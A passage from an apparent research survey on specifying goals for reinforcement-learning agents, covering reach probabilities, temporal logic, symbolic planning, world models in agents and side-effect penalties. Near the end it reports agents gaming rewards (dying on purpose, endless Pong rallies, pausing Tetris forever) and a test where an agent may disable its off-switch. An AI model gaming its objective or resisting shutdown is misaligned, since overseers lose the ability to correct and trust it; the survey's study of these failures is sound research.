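The agent plans by searching through sequences of skills. It can rule some out by looking only at the collected items. The badger has to get the key before the honey and flowers, because their smell would wake the bear guarding the key. A sequence that starts with the honey breaks this rule on any map, so the agent can discard it. The best sequence for the badger succeeds with probability 0.3 and breaks a constraint with probability 0.7.

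The number of sequences can still grow exponentially. In another example, a driver earns $1 by picking up passengers at two hotels and taking them to the airport, and needs $10 to get into a bar. Earning $10 takes 30 skills in a row, and with three skills to choose from at each point, there are 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion, sequences. If the driver treats a whole trip as a fourth skill, the search needs to go only ten skills deep and covers 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences. Such shortcuts don't always work, because some problems can't be solved with the longer skills alone.

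Ringstrom and Schrater's search also chooses a fixed sequence in advance. They leave plans that respond to chance for future work. With such a plan, if the west half of the basement had a slow passage to the boiler, a robot could take it only when the lift opens on that side.

### Is reward the obstacle?

Ringstrom and Schrater argue that maximizing reward conflicts with composing skills, and they present their method as reward-free. But their equation for κ has the same form as a Bellman equation:

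κ(x) = max_a [f_g f_c + (1 − f_g) f_c Σ P(x′ | x, a) κ(x′)]

V(x) = max_a [r + γ Σ P(x′ | x, a) V(x′)]

The two match if the reward r is f_g f_c, the probability of succeeding now, and the discount γ is (1 − f_g) f_c, the probability that the task continues. This discount depends on the state and action, which Bowling and colleagues' version of the reward hypothesis allows. So κ is the optimal value for a particular reward, even though the method is called reward-free.

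κ composes no better than other values do. It is 0.9 for entering the basement, because the lift is the most reliable way down, but an agent can't tell from this number that the ramp is better for the boiler. The kernel contains the missing information, and an agent can calculate a kernel for any policy, including one that it learned from rewards. Ringstrom and Schrater show how to do this by following the policy forward from each state and recording when it first reaches a rewarded or penalized state. They object that this requires extra work after the agent has found its policy, but their own method also needs equations for the kernel, besides the one for κ.

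With a kernel, ordinary values can be chained too:

V₁₂(x) = V₁(x) + Σ γᵗ η₁(x′, t | x) V₂(x′).

Here V₁ is the expected reward during skill 1, and V₂ is the expected reward of skill 2 from wherever skill 1 ends. Suppose taking the lift gives a reward of −1, taking the ramp gives −3 and reaching the boiler gives 10, with no discount. The expected total reward is then −1 + 0.45 × 10 = 3.5 for the lift and −3 + 0.70 × 10 = 4 for the ramp. Sutton, Precup and Singh's 1999 work on options already described each skill by its expected reward and a discounted prediction of where it ends. The gain therefore comes from recording where skills end, which an agent can do without giving up reward.

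Ringstrom and Schrater have a stronger case when they argue that values are hard to interpret. If the reward is 1 for success and −1 for breaking a constraint, a skill that succeeds 70% of the time and breaks a constraint the other 30% has a value of 0.4. So does a skill that succeeds 40% of the time and never breaks a constraint. A safety inspector would want to know which skill the robot was using. The kernel shows the difference, but neither V nor κ gives the probability of a violation.

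### Formulas, automata and extended states

The basement task has only two stages, but longer tasks need a way to keep track of progress. *Constraint Satisfaction Propagation* (Ringstrom and Schrater, 2019) gives the example of a detective who has to question two witnesses and then arrest two suspects before they all leave town. The order within each pair doesn't matter. A reward for completing the task depends on what the detective has already done, so the state has to include this history. Recording four yes-or-no facts multiplies the number of states by 16, and each further subgoal doubles it.

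The required order makes the problem smaller. The detective can't arrest anyone before questioning both witnesses, so only seven of the 16 combinations occur in a successful run. A finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of internal states as events occur, can store just these seven stages and a state for failure. The saving depends on the task, and there is none if the subgoals can come in any order.

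Designers can write such tasks in linear temporal logic, or LTL, a language that computer scientists first used to check whether systems behave correctly. It adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not":

- X p: p is true at the next step.
- F p: p is true eventually.
- G p: p is always true.
- p U q: q eventually becomes true, and p is true until then.

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) translates three standard control problems into LTL. Balancing a pole is "G up", driving a car to the top of a hill is "F goal", and swinging a pendulum up and keeping it there is "F G up".

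The delivery robot from the first section works in a ring of five places: coffee room, mail room, hallway, office and lab. Suppose it starts in the coffee room and has to visit the mail room and then the office, without entering the wet hallway on the way. The formula is

(not hallway) U (mail room and ((not hallway) U office)).

Standard software can turn the formula into an automaton. The table shows how its internal state changes with the robot's location.

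| Progress so far | Mail room | Hallway | Office | Coffee room or lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Mail visited | Failed | Start | Start |
| Mail visited | Mail visited | Failed | Done | Mail visited |
| Done | Done | Done | Done | Done |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The robot has to pass through the coffee room twice, turning towards the mail room the first time and towards the lab the second. A policy that always takes the same action in the same place can't do this. The robot can instead plan with extended states, each of which combines a place with a stage of progress. Five places and four stages give 20 extended states, and the goal region consists of the five in which progress is "done". The probability of reaching this region equals the probability that the run satisfies the formula, so the methods for reaching a set of states apply again.

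The same automaton becomes a reward machine if the designer attaches a reward of 1 to the move from "mail visited" to "done" and 0 to every other move. This reward depends on history if the state is only the robot's location, but it is Markov on the extended state. For a task that ends, the formula, the reward machine and the region are therefore three ways to write the same goal.

Tasks that never end, such as patrolling two rooms, need a Büchi automaton. A run satisfies the formula if it passes through certain marked states of the automaton infinitely often. One visit isn't enough, so the goal isn't simply a region to reach. But if the planner knows the transition probabilities and the automaton has a suitable form, it can find the sets of extended states in which the agent can keep visiting marked states forever, and then plan to reach one of those sets.

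### Learning without a discount

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities has to learn from experience, and most learning methods for LTL discount the reward for completing the task. Xuan and Wang (2026) point out in *Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning* that the discounted value can differ substantially from the true probability of success. They consider co-safe formulas, which a finite run is enough to satisfy.

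Simply removing the discount brings back the false solutions that affect κ, so a learner may choose to do nothing forever rather than take an action that reaches the goal half the time.

Xuan and Wang's solution uses a discount only to find the states from which the current policy never succeeds. These are the states whose discounted value is 0, whatever the discount factor. The algorithm fixes their values at 0 and then estimates the other values without a discount, which leaves only one solution. It changes the policy only where another action is strictly better, and repeats these steps until the policy stops changing. Xuan and Wang prove that this finds an optimal policy if the estimates are accurate enough, and they confirm the result on a grid where moves can fail.

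### Skills for formulas the agent has never seen

If the agent learned each formula separately, it wouldn't reuse what it already knows. Stored skills can help, but only if they fit the new task. An agent that can fetch a blue object and can fetch a box can do one after the other. Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues (2022) observe in *Skill Machines* that it can't use those two skills to fetch a blue object that isn't a box and then a box that isn't blue. Even three yes-or-no facts give 2⁸ = 256 different conditions that a stage of a task might require.

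Skill Machines build the skill for each stage with the Boolean Task Algebra, but they also record whether the robot has broken a constraint on the way, so that "never enter a blue region" becomes part of the description of the end state. For a new formula, the agent then does the following:

- It turns the formula into a reward machine.
- It plans on the reward machine alone, as if it could choose any move, to find the best next stage and the moves that make success impossible.
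- At each stage, it combines its stored skills into one that brings about the best move and avoids the fatal ones.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that this policy completes the task if outcomes are certain and the agent can bring about every move of the machine from every state of the environment. The second condition excludes the west half of the basement, from which the agent couldn't reach the boiler. Even when both conditions hold, the route may still be longer than necessary. Suppose one coffee machine is 2 steps from the agent and 10 from the office, and another is 3 steps from the agent and 4 from the office. The agent goes to the nearer coffee machine and takes 12 steps in total instead of 7.

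In a grid-world office, the agent practised 11 basic skills for 100,000 steps and could then attempt four tasks without further training. The hardest was to deliver mail until none was left, deliver coffee while people were in the office, and then patrol four rooms, all without breaking any decorations. Ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, failed completely at this task even after 400,000 training steps. The combined skills were close to optimal from the start, and using them to guide Q-learning gave the best results overall. In a video game where the agent saw only images, the combined skills were also close to optimal on average, but small errors sometimes added up to failure on the tasks with difficult constraints.

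Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof applied their method of combining sets of goals to Skill Machines. Their version combined skills faster than the original method and succeeded about as often.

Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, train a single policy to satisfy unseen formulas, including those for tasks that never end. Their method, GenZ-LTL, uses the automaton to split the task into reach-avoid goals, and the policy receives only the current goal. If several goals would advance the task, the agent uses learned values to help choose between them. If it makes no progress for too long, it switches to another goal.

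GenZ-LTL treats the conditions to avoid as strict limits, because breaking one makes the whole formula false. Earlier methods usually just subtracted a penalty at the end of a failed run. GenZ-LTL also simplifies what the agent sees. Once the current goal is fixed, the agent needs to know only whether to reach or avoid an object, not its colour. Five yes-or-no facts give 32 possible labels, and a robot might need a separate distance sensor for each. GenZ-LTL reduces these to two readings, one for the target and one for the nearest thing to avoid. This works only if the sensors for different labels are of the same kind.

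In navigation tasks, GenZ-LTL did substantially better on unseen formulas than earlier methods, including one that gives the policy the whole sequence of upcoming goals. This is surprising given the basement example, where an agent that ignores the next goal takes the lift. It is likely because a policy with only one goal as input is much easier to learn, and a robot moving around an open space can usually recover from arriving in an awkward place. Looking ahead should matter more in buildings with one-way doors.

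All these methods rely on a labelling function, which specifies which facts are true in each state. If the function labels a blue region as green, the agent can satisfy the formula according to those labels and still do what the designer prohibited.

### What an agent can learn from finite data

Yang and colleagues proved a limit on learning temporal goals. An algorithm can be guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy with high probability, after a number of trials calculated in advance, only if the goal's formula is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps always settles whether it is satisfied. The number of trials may depend on the required accuracy and confidence and on how many states and actions there are, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. "Reach the goal within 100 steps" is finitary, but "eventually reach the goal" and "never enter the hallway" are not.

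The proof uses an agent with two possible actions. One leads to the goal with probability p and the other leads to a dead end with probability p. Otherwise, nothing happens. An agent that keeps taking the right action is certain to succeed eventually, however small p is, but until it has seen one of the actions take effect, it can only guess which one is right. To choose a nearly optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs at least

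N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

trials. For 90% confidence, this is 161 trials if p is 0.01 and 16,094 if p is 0.0001. Since the agent doesn't know p, no number of trials is certain to be enough. A simulator that lets it try any action in any state doesn't help.

Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms on this problem, with values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001. The number of trials needed to find a nearly optimal policy 90% of the time rose steeply as p fell.

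Discounted reward doesn't have this problem, because it gives little weight to success in the distant future. With p = 0.0001 and a discount factor of 0.99, always taking the right action is worth only about 0.01, so an agent that guesses wrong loses very little. A deadline has the same effect. With a deadline of 100 steps, for example, the right action succeeds only about 1% of the time. Without a deadline, reach probability can jump, as it did for the robot leaving the coffee room, so a tiny error in the agent's estimate of p can completely change a policy's value. A later paper, *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), gives a form of continuity as a sufficient condition for learnability in this sense.

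The theorem applies to the simplest goal region as well as to elaborate formulas. The difference it establishes between the two ways of writing a goal concerns what an agent can learn, not which policies rank highest under the goal.

Yang and colleagues describe four ways around the limit:

- The designer can set a deadline, which makes the formula finitary.
- The algorithm can report how far its policy might be from the best one. In the worst case, this margin is 1, which guarantees nothing.
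- The designer can supply facts about the environment, such as the smallest transition probability that isn't 0.
- The designer can replace the formula with a similar objective that is easier to learn.

Many methods replace the formula with a reward that has adjustable settings, such as a discount factor. The best policy for the reward becomes the best policy for the formula as the settings approach a limit, but the agent can never use the limit itself. The 2023 paper therefore treats these rewards as proxies. The translation from formula to reward can also contain mistakes. Sadigh and colleagues proposed the first such method in 2014, and in 2019 Hahn and colleagues found cases in which it rewarded the wrong behaviour.

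Xuan and Wang's exact method is also subject to this limit. In practice, it treats a state as hopeless if its estimated discounted value is below a small threshold, and the proof requires this threshold to be lower than the smallest nonzero true value. With p = 0.0001, a discount factor of 0.99 and a threshold of 0.02, the algorithm would reject a policy that is certain to reach the goal.

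## Planning with symbols

A robot with a few dozen skills can't try every sequence of them, so it has to predict which sequences will work. Symbolic planners do this by reasoning about sets of states. A symbol such as "in the basement" names a test that each state passes or fails, and so the set of states that pass. "And", "or" and "not" combine these sets, as they do goal regions. If the rules for combining names match what happens to the sets, a planner can work with the names alone, without camera images or joint angles.

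In most earlier systems, a designer chose the symbols. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, argue that a robot's skills determine which symbols it needs. They compare three robots that must fetch a key and open a lock. One is in a small grid, one is in a large grid, and the third is a real machine with cameras and motors. If all three have skills for approaching the key and the lock, picking up the key and using it, they can plan with the same four yes-or-no facts: whether the robot is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it holds the key, and whether the lock is open. Planning is therefore no harder for the real machine, although its skills are much harder to build.

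### Which sets a plan depends on

Suppose a robot may start anywhere in a set Z and is to run skill 1 and then skill 2. It can be sure of starting skill 1 only if Z lies inside that skill's precondition, the set of states where the skill can begin. Let Z₁ be the image of Z, which contains every state where skill 1 might leave the robot. As in a chain of funnels, the plan is sure to work only if Z₁ also lies inside the precondition of skill 2. Longer plans repeat this check for each skill, and the same check covers the goal if the goal region is treated as the precondition of a final skill that does nothing.

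A plan is certain to succeed exactly when it passes all these tests. A planner therefore needs a name for each skill's precondition and a way to calculate images. Konidaris and colleagues prove that these are enough to judge every possible plan, and that no correct test can use less.

In the basement example, a planner whose only symbol is "in the basement" can't distinguish the lift from a staircase that always leads east. It needs the symbol "in the east half", because the skill "go to the boiler" can start only there. It doesn't need a symbol for the colour of the walls.

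Images can be hard to calculate. In the worst case, a skill sends every starting state to its own arbitrary result, and the only way to describe the skill is to list every starting state with its result. Konidaris and colleagues identify two common kinds of skill that avoid this problem.

Some skills end in the same small set of states wherever they begin. The planner can then draw a graph with one node per skill and an arrow from skill i to skill j if every state where i can end lies inside the precondition of j. Building the graph takes about n² tests for n skills, and planning then means finding a path through it. The result of a skill such as "walk through the door you are facing" depends on the door, but the designer can split it into one skill per door. The graph limits which goals a plan can guarantee. If a skill can end anywhere within a metre of the boiler, a plan that finishes with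 it can't guarantee ending within a centimetre.

Other skills change a few variables and leave the rest unchanged, as when a robot moves one object in a crowded room. To find the image, the planner removes all constraints on the changed variables, adds the skill's result and keeps everything else. In symbols, this is the list of added and deleted facts that classical planners already use.

*From Skills to Symbols* demonstrates the method in a simulated playroom. An agent with an eye, a hand and a marker has 20 skills and receives 33 continuous measurements. Its hardest task is to make a toy monkey cry out, which happens if a ball hits a bell while the music is on and the lights are off. The agent can press the music button only with the lights on, so it has to turn them on, start the music and turn them off again. The conversion produced 20 symbols. With these, a standard planner found a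 plan of 13 skills in about 3 milliseconds, while a simple search directly on the sets took about 3 seconds. The plan works for every arrangement of the objects in the room.

### From sets to probabilities

A robot can learn these sets by using its skills. Each attempt shows whether a skill can start in the current state, and each completed run provides an example of where it ends. In the playroom, 5,000 positive and negative examples per set produced descriptions that looked right but were useless for planning.

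A subset test has no tolerance for small errors. Suppose the hand skill stops within 0.05 units of a button, and the pressing skill works from within 0.05 units. If the robot learns 0.051 for the first distance and 0.049 for the second, the test fails. The planner then finds that the robot can never guarantee a button press, although the robot always can.

Konidaris and colleagues therefore replace the sets with probabilities. A distribution describes where the robot is likely to be, and a classifier estimates the probability that a skill can start from each state. The planner multiplies together the probability that each skill can start, given that the earlier ones have run. For the basement lift, this gives the correct probability of reaching the boiler, 0.45, whereas a set would show only which outcomes are possible.

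The same calculation can add up expected rewards. In one computer game, an agent learned a rule for jumping from a block to a ledge. The jump succeeds with probability 0.53, with an average reward of −36. If it fails, the reward is −62, because the character has to fall to the floor before it can do anything else. A planner can use this rule to weigh the chance of success against the negative reward.

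The game's full task is to find a key, unlock a door and bring treasure back to the start, which takes at least 42 skills and about 3,800 basic moves. After 4,000 randomly chosen skill executions, the agent had 345 rules and could find a policy in 0.18 seconds. Many of the rules were useless because they described positions inside solid blocks that the character could never occupy.

### A bottle, a cupboard and a light switch

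The main test used a real two-armed robot called Anathema Device, which had to move a bottle between a cooler and a cupboard. Nobody gave the robot the following rules. It needed both hands free to open either container. A bright lamp inside the cupboard blinded its camera, so it had to turn the lamp off before it could handle the bottle there, but the open cupboard door blocked the switch.

The robot learned from 167 skill executions. Its depth images, position and joint angles were compressed into 30 numbers, from which it derived 12 symbolic operators. It then planned how to move the bottle in each direction, which took 5 milliseconds one way and 4 the other. To take the bottle from the cooler to the cupboard, it opened the cooler, drove to the cupboard, turned off the lamp, opened the door and then went back for the bottle.

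Some of the symbols match what a person would choose, such as "the cupboard is open". The robot had no symbol for "the bottle is in the cupboard", because it could infer this when the bottle was neither in the cooler nor in its hand. An error in one compressed image also led it to learn a false rule, that driving to the cupboard flips the light switch about 4% of the time, but the plans still worked.

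In the experiment, the robot discovered the order of operations from its own data, but the researchers wrote the skills, chose which ones to practise so that the data covered every situation, and attached printed markers to the objects for the skills to find. The robot also copied hidden parts of the scene from earlier images, because the method assumes that the robot can observe everything relevant.

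Another weakness, according to *Learning Portable Representations*, is that the learned symbols are tied to the current task. A robot that has learned "the cupboard is open" as a pattern of points in one room has to relearn it in the next.

Vision-language models, which are trained on images and text, can provide more general symbols. In *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025), Athalye and colleagues use such a model to propose many candidate facts from a few demonstrations, then use an optimisation procedure to select a small set useful for planning. At test time, the vision-language model determines from camera images which facts are true. A phrase such as "the cup is on the table" applies in any kitchen, but its ordinary meaning may not match the precondition of a particular gripper skill. The proposed symbols therefore have to be checked against the robot's skills, which Konidaris and colleagues'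 symbols fit by construction.

### Equally far in opposite directions

Symbols keep information that a single value can lose. Suppose an agent stands on a line of whole numbers and can step left or right. A goal one step to the left and a goal one step to the right have the same value, but they require opposite actions.

*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park et al., 2026) shows that this causes failures in a common type of learning system. A high-level policy picks a subgoal several steps ahead and passes a compressed code for it to a low-level policy, which chooses the actions to reach the subgoal. HIQL, an influential method, learns this code while learning to predict values. On the line, the distance to the goal would be a perfect code for predicting values, but it would leave out the direction, which the low-level policy needs.

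An agent that knew the goal could use the value function to compare the two neighbouring positions and step towards the better one. The low-level policy can't make this comparison because it receives only a code calculated for its present position, so the value function isn't the only cause of the problem.

Hyeon and colleagues measure the loss with mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let S be the state, G the goal, Z the code and A the best action. The action gap is

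Δ_A = I(A; G | S, Z),

the information that the goal would still provide about the best action to someone who already knew the state and the code. A code is action-sufficient if this gap is 0. If the code also determines the value V exactly, the gap can be written as

Δ_A = I(A; G | S, V) − I(A; Z | S, V).

The first term is the uncertainty about the action that remains among goals of equal value, and the second is how much of that uncertainty the code removes. If the two goals on the line are equally likely, the first term is 1 bit. The gap is then 1 bit for a code that contains only the distance, which removes none of the uncertainty, and zero for a code that contains the signed difference, which removes all of it.

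The paper tests this in a 4 × 4 grid where an agent picks up and moves two cubes. The problem is small enough to calculate every quantity exactly. Across many different codes, success depended much more on the action gap than on how well the code preserved the value. Codes that kept only the directions to the relevant positions tended to succeed, although they lost the distances needed to predict values. A code that contained only the value did badly.

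The remedy is to train the code and the low-level policy together to predict good actions. Hyeon and colleagues prove that if this training gets within ε of the best possible loss, the action gap is at most ε. The table shows success rates on OGBench for HIQL with an improved value-learning method.

| Task | Code learned from values | Code learned from actions |
|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 26% | 42% |
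| Three cubes | 16% | 41% |
| Four cubes | 1% | 28% |
| Scene | 56% | 78% |
| Cubes, seen through images | 5% | 53% |
| Scene, seen through images | 23% | 53% |

Even when given perfect subgoals in the cube tasks, the low-level policy with the value-based code did much worse than the other policy, so poor subgoals don't explain the weak results in the middle column. Unreliable values don't explain them either, since the learned values rose steadily along the best routes.

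The gains were smaller with noisier training data. With two cubes, for example, success rose from 25% to 29%. A method without subgoals reached 69% on the ordinary two-cube task, so using a hierarchy can lower success by more than a better code raises it. Passing on the complete subgoal preserves everything about the action, but success was only 27% with two cubes and 23% with three, probably because the high-level policy then has to predict many irrelevant details.

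### Why a planner may still want reward

Another of Ringstrom and Schrater's arguments against reward is that a value function learned for one reward becomes unreliable when the reward changes. But a skill that ignores reward along the way can be a poor building block for a plan.

Suppose the delivery robot is in the mail room with the coffee and the mail, and has a skill for getting to the office in as few moves as possible. The skill goes through the wet hallway, which takes two moves, while the dry route takes three. The best plan takes the dry route, so a planner can't use this skill, even if the planner can predict perfectly where the skill ends and how its route scores. It would have to build the dry route from single moves.

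Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2023) propose a different way to train skills in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The skill earns the original reward on the way, plus a bonus that depends on the state where it stops. For the delivery robot, let b be the bonus for stopping in the office, with γ = 0.9. The two routes are then worth

- dry route: 0.9³ × b = 0.729b
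- hallway: 0.95 × 0.9² × b − 1 = 0.770b − 1.

The skill takes the dry route if the bonus b is below about 25. Handing over both items on arrival is worth 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5, so a bonus of that size gives the right skill. A bonus of 30 would send the robot back through the hallway. The designer therefore has to choose the bonus carefully, which a plain target set wouldn't require.

Sutton, Machado and colleagues tested the idea in a grid with two rooms. The shortest way to the doorway between them crosses an area where each step has a reward of −1, and the best route goes around it. Adding a skill that took these rewards into account let the planner find good values with less computation than it needed with single moves alone. Adding a skill that took the shortest path to the doorway didn't help.

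This is a good argument for including costs when training a skill, but the planner still needed a model of where each skill ends.

### A model hidden in a policy

A planner uses a model of the world and a goal to work out what to do. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) go from behaviour back to the model. They prove that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals, someone who can observe only its choices can reconstruct the transition probabilities of its environment.

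Goals can be built from simple parts in a fragment of temporal logic. Each part requires the agent to reach a set of state–action pairs now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of parts to achieve in order, and a composite goal consists of one or more such lists, any one of which is enough to achieve it. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to carry out a series of repair steps on a broken machine or to find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the length of its longest list.

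For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. An agent with δ = 0.1, for example, succeeds at least 90% as often as an ideal one.

The proof relies on either-or goals, because an agent's choice between two alternatives shows which is more likely to succeed. Suppose an observer wants to know the probability p that a push opens a stiff door, which swings shut again afterwards. The agent must push the door ten times, and it can succeed in one of two ways:

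- the door opens at most r times
- the door opens more than r times.

The agent has to commit with its first action, for example by pressing a red or a blue button. If p is 0.6, the door opens at most five times with probability 0.37 and at most six times with probability 0.62. An ideal agent therefore chooses "more than r" when r is 5 and "at most r" when r is 6. An observer who sees the agent's choice change between these two values of r can conclude that p is between about 0.55 and 0.65, and more pushes would narrow this range.

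For an imperfect agent, the switch may come slightly too early or too late. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate of p is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

| True probability p | Depth n | δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.073 |
| 0.6 | 10,001 | 0.1 | 0.0073 |
| 0.6 | 101 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 0.001 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.0047 |

Making the goals 100 times deeper reduces the error by a factor of 10. Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as the ideal one must encode an accurate model if it keeps to that standard on deep enough goals. In the last row, however, the error of 0.0047 is nearly five times the true probability, so an agent can meet the standard without distinguishing a one-in-a-thousand accident from an impossible one.

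The result depends on the depth of the agent's goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent's goals all concern the next step, its behavior can't be used to derive useful bounds on the transition probabilities, even if the agent is perfect. Such an agent only needs to know which action is best, not how likely that action is to work.

In a test of the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover these agents. Even so, the average error of the reconstructed model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent still did well on average.

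### Limits of the theorem

The agents in the theorem are "general" in an unusual sense. The requirement that a door open at most six times in ten pushes combines 848 different sequences of results, and few people would test a household robot on such a goal. A robot could fetch and clean very well but fail badly at goals like this. The proof needs only about n goals, but they must be of this kind or similarly informative.

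*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) uses much simpler goals, in which the agent chooses between only two sequences at a time, r successes in a row or s failures in a row. If p is the probability of success, the choice shows whether pʳ is larger than (1 − p)ˢ. When p is 0.6, for example, an ideal agent prefers one failure to two successes, so p² < 1 − p and p must be below 0.618. It also prefers seven successes to four failures, so p must be above 0.596. With these goals, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than in the original theorem.

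The original theorem applies only to agents that always make the same choice in the same situation. Cifuentes extends it to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half. At one half, an agent could toss a coin between the two alternatives every time, and an observer would learn nothing from its choices.

Cifuentes also covers environments that the agent can't fully observe. Even an agent that sees nothing can satisfy the counting goals by moving at random, since it will eventually make the required number of attempts. Its only real decision is the first one, where it picks the more likely alternative, and it may reach the goal without knowing it. If the goals referred to the agent's observations instead of the true states, a blind agent could be optimal without any knowledge of the environment. The extension depends on measuring success by the probability of reaching the goal,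 however long that takes. Cifuentes warns that the result might also fail if slow success were discounted, because moving at random would no longer be good enough.

Both papers assume that the agent can get from every state to every other state. This excludes any environment with a dead end, such as the delivery robot's, where the robot can't get up after a fall. The proofs rely on the agent trying the same action repeatedly, which it can't do if the action may destroy it.

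The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses the model an observer can extract to plan. Richens and colleagues are explicit that their claim is about the information present in the policy. They hope such models will help people check what capable agents are likely to do. The weakness with rare events matters for that purpose, since a safety inspector would be most interested in rare accidents.

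## What goes wrong when the goal is written wrongly

So far, the designer has understood both ways of writing a goal. Rani and colleagues instead tested 30 people recruited online, 21 of whom had never taken an AI course. They used three small worlds: a robot that moves a suitcase, an arm that stacks blocks, and a self-driving car that has to carry a passenger without running out of battery. Each world had about six or seven facts and four or five actions.

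Half of the participants watched a video of some behaviour and wrote an objective that would produce it. They did this once with a goal, by listing facts to be achieved, and once with a reward, by filling in a table of scores, such as 50 points for ending the task while the robot is holding the suitcase. The other half saw a finished objective and picked the matching behaviour from three videos. Two smaller follow-up studies repeated the writing task with changes.

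| Study | People | Objectives of each kind | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 45 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos show when facts become false | 5 | 15 | 73% | 67% |
| Suitcase task only, scores for facts without actions | 15 | 15 | 67% | 67% |

Rani and colleagues had expected goals to be easier to write correctly than rewards, but when the videos showed facts becoming false, people wrote correct goals about as often as correct rewards. The most common error was to list a fact that was true only for part of the video. For example, people wrote "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot puts the suitcase down at the end. All the facts in a goal must be true at the same time, so no plan could achieve such a list. These participants were describing the whole video in a notation meant only for its final state. Temporal logic would have suited them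 better, since "eventually holding the suitcase, and eventually the suitcase is delivered" is a correct description. A reward can also include a fact that is true only for a while, because points for picking up the suitcase can be a bonus along the way.

Different marking rules may explain part of the gap in the main study. An incomplete list of facts was marked wrong, but a reward was marked correct even if other behaviours tied with the intended one. Four of the 45 rewards passed only because of this rule, and without them the share of rewards marked correct falls to 38%.

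People still preferred goals. They rated the workload of writing goals at 9.4 on a scale from 0 to 20, compared with 12.7 for rewards, and took about 80% longer to write rewards. Of those who wrote objectives, 87% found goals easier and 73% found them more intuitive. Predicting behaviour was easy with both. Participants picked the right video 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards, with no significant difference in workload or time.

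The study's samples were small, every action had only one possible outcome, and the facts were few enough to read through. Participants had also already seen the right behaviour, whereas a designer usually knows only the result they want and leaves the agent to find the behaviour. The study therefore did not test the harder skill of foreseeing what else the agent might do.

### Broken vases and endless rallies

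As in the example of the vase in the lab, neither a goal region nor a reward protects anything it leaves out. With a reward, an agent may also find a source of points that the designer never intended. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) mentions a game-playing agent that died on purpose to avoid a level where points were harder to get. Another agent, trained on a learned estimate of the reward, kept a Pong ball in play indefinitely.

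An agent gains nothing by reaching a goal region twice, which rules out the endless rally. But an agent can satisfy an avoidance goal without doing anything useful. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) recalls a program called PlayFun that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. If the goal is to stay out of the set of lost positions, pausing fully achieves it, just as walking between cells 1 and 4 did for a robot that only had to avoid the stairwell.

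### Penalties for closing off options

Listing everything the robot might break is hopeless, so researchers have looked for a general measure of side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

r − β d(s; s′).

Here s is the state the agent has reached, s′ is a baseline state it would otherwise be in, d measures how much worse s is than s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable weight, an agent that has to make an omelette will still break eggs, because it can't earn the reward any other way, and an agent that has to cross a room will take a few extra steps to go around a vase.

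The simplest choice for d is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. Let R(x; y) be the highest expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps from x to y. Without a discount, this is the reach probability for a goal region that contains only y. The penalty 1 − R(s; s′) is then already at its maximum after one irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more for free. Relative reachability instead asks how many states the agent has cut itself off from:

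d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where the sum runs over all states y. Attainable utility makes the same comparison with policy values:

d(s; s′) = (1/n) Σ |Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)|,

where Vᵢ is the highest value the agent could achieve under the i-th of n auxiliary rewards. The two measures mirror the two ways of writing a goal. Relative reachability treats every state as a goal somebody might set later, and attainable utility uses a collection of rewards that somebody might set later.

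With either measure, adding the vase to the state can be enough to protect it, without anyone specifying that vases matter. How strongly it is protected depends on the measure. Suppose a building has many vases, the robot can go anywhere and break any of them, and there is no discount. Under relative reachability, breaking the first vase makes half of all states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking a second raises the penalty to 0.75, and a tenth adds less than 0.001. The penalty grows with each broken vase, but a robot that has already broken several has little reason to spare the next. With an auxiliary reward that counts intact vases, each broken vase would add the same penalty.

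Turner and colleagues didn't choose auxiliary rewards to suit the task. They drew them at random and gave the agent the reward

R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing),

which compares taking action a with doing nothing for one step. The denominator keeps the penalty from depending on the scale of the auxiliary rewards. In their small grid worlds, as few as five random rewards were enough to prevent side effects. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the values of different goals are correlated: an accident that hinders one goal usually hinders many others, including the one the designer should have written down.

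They then compared the two measures on five tests.

| Test | What the agent should not do | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Push a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Damage | Bump into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Correction | Disable its off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Offset | Rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back | Passes | Fails | Passes |
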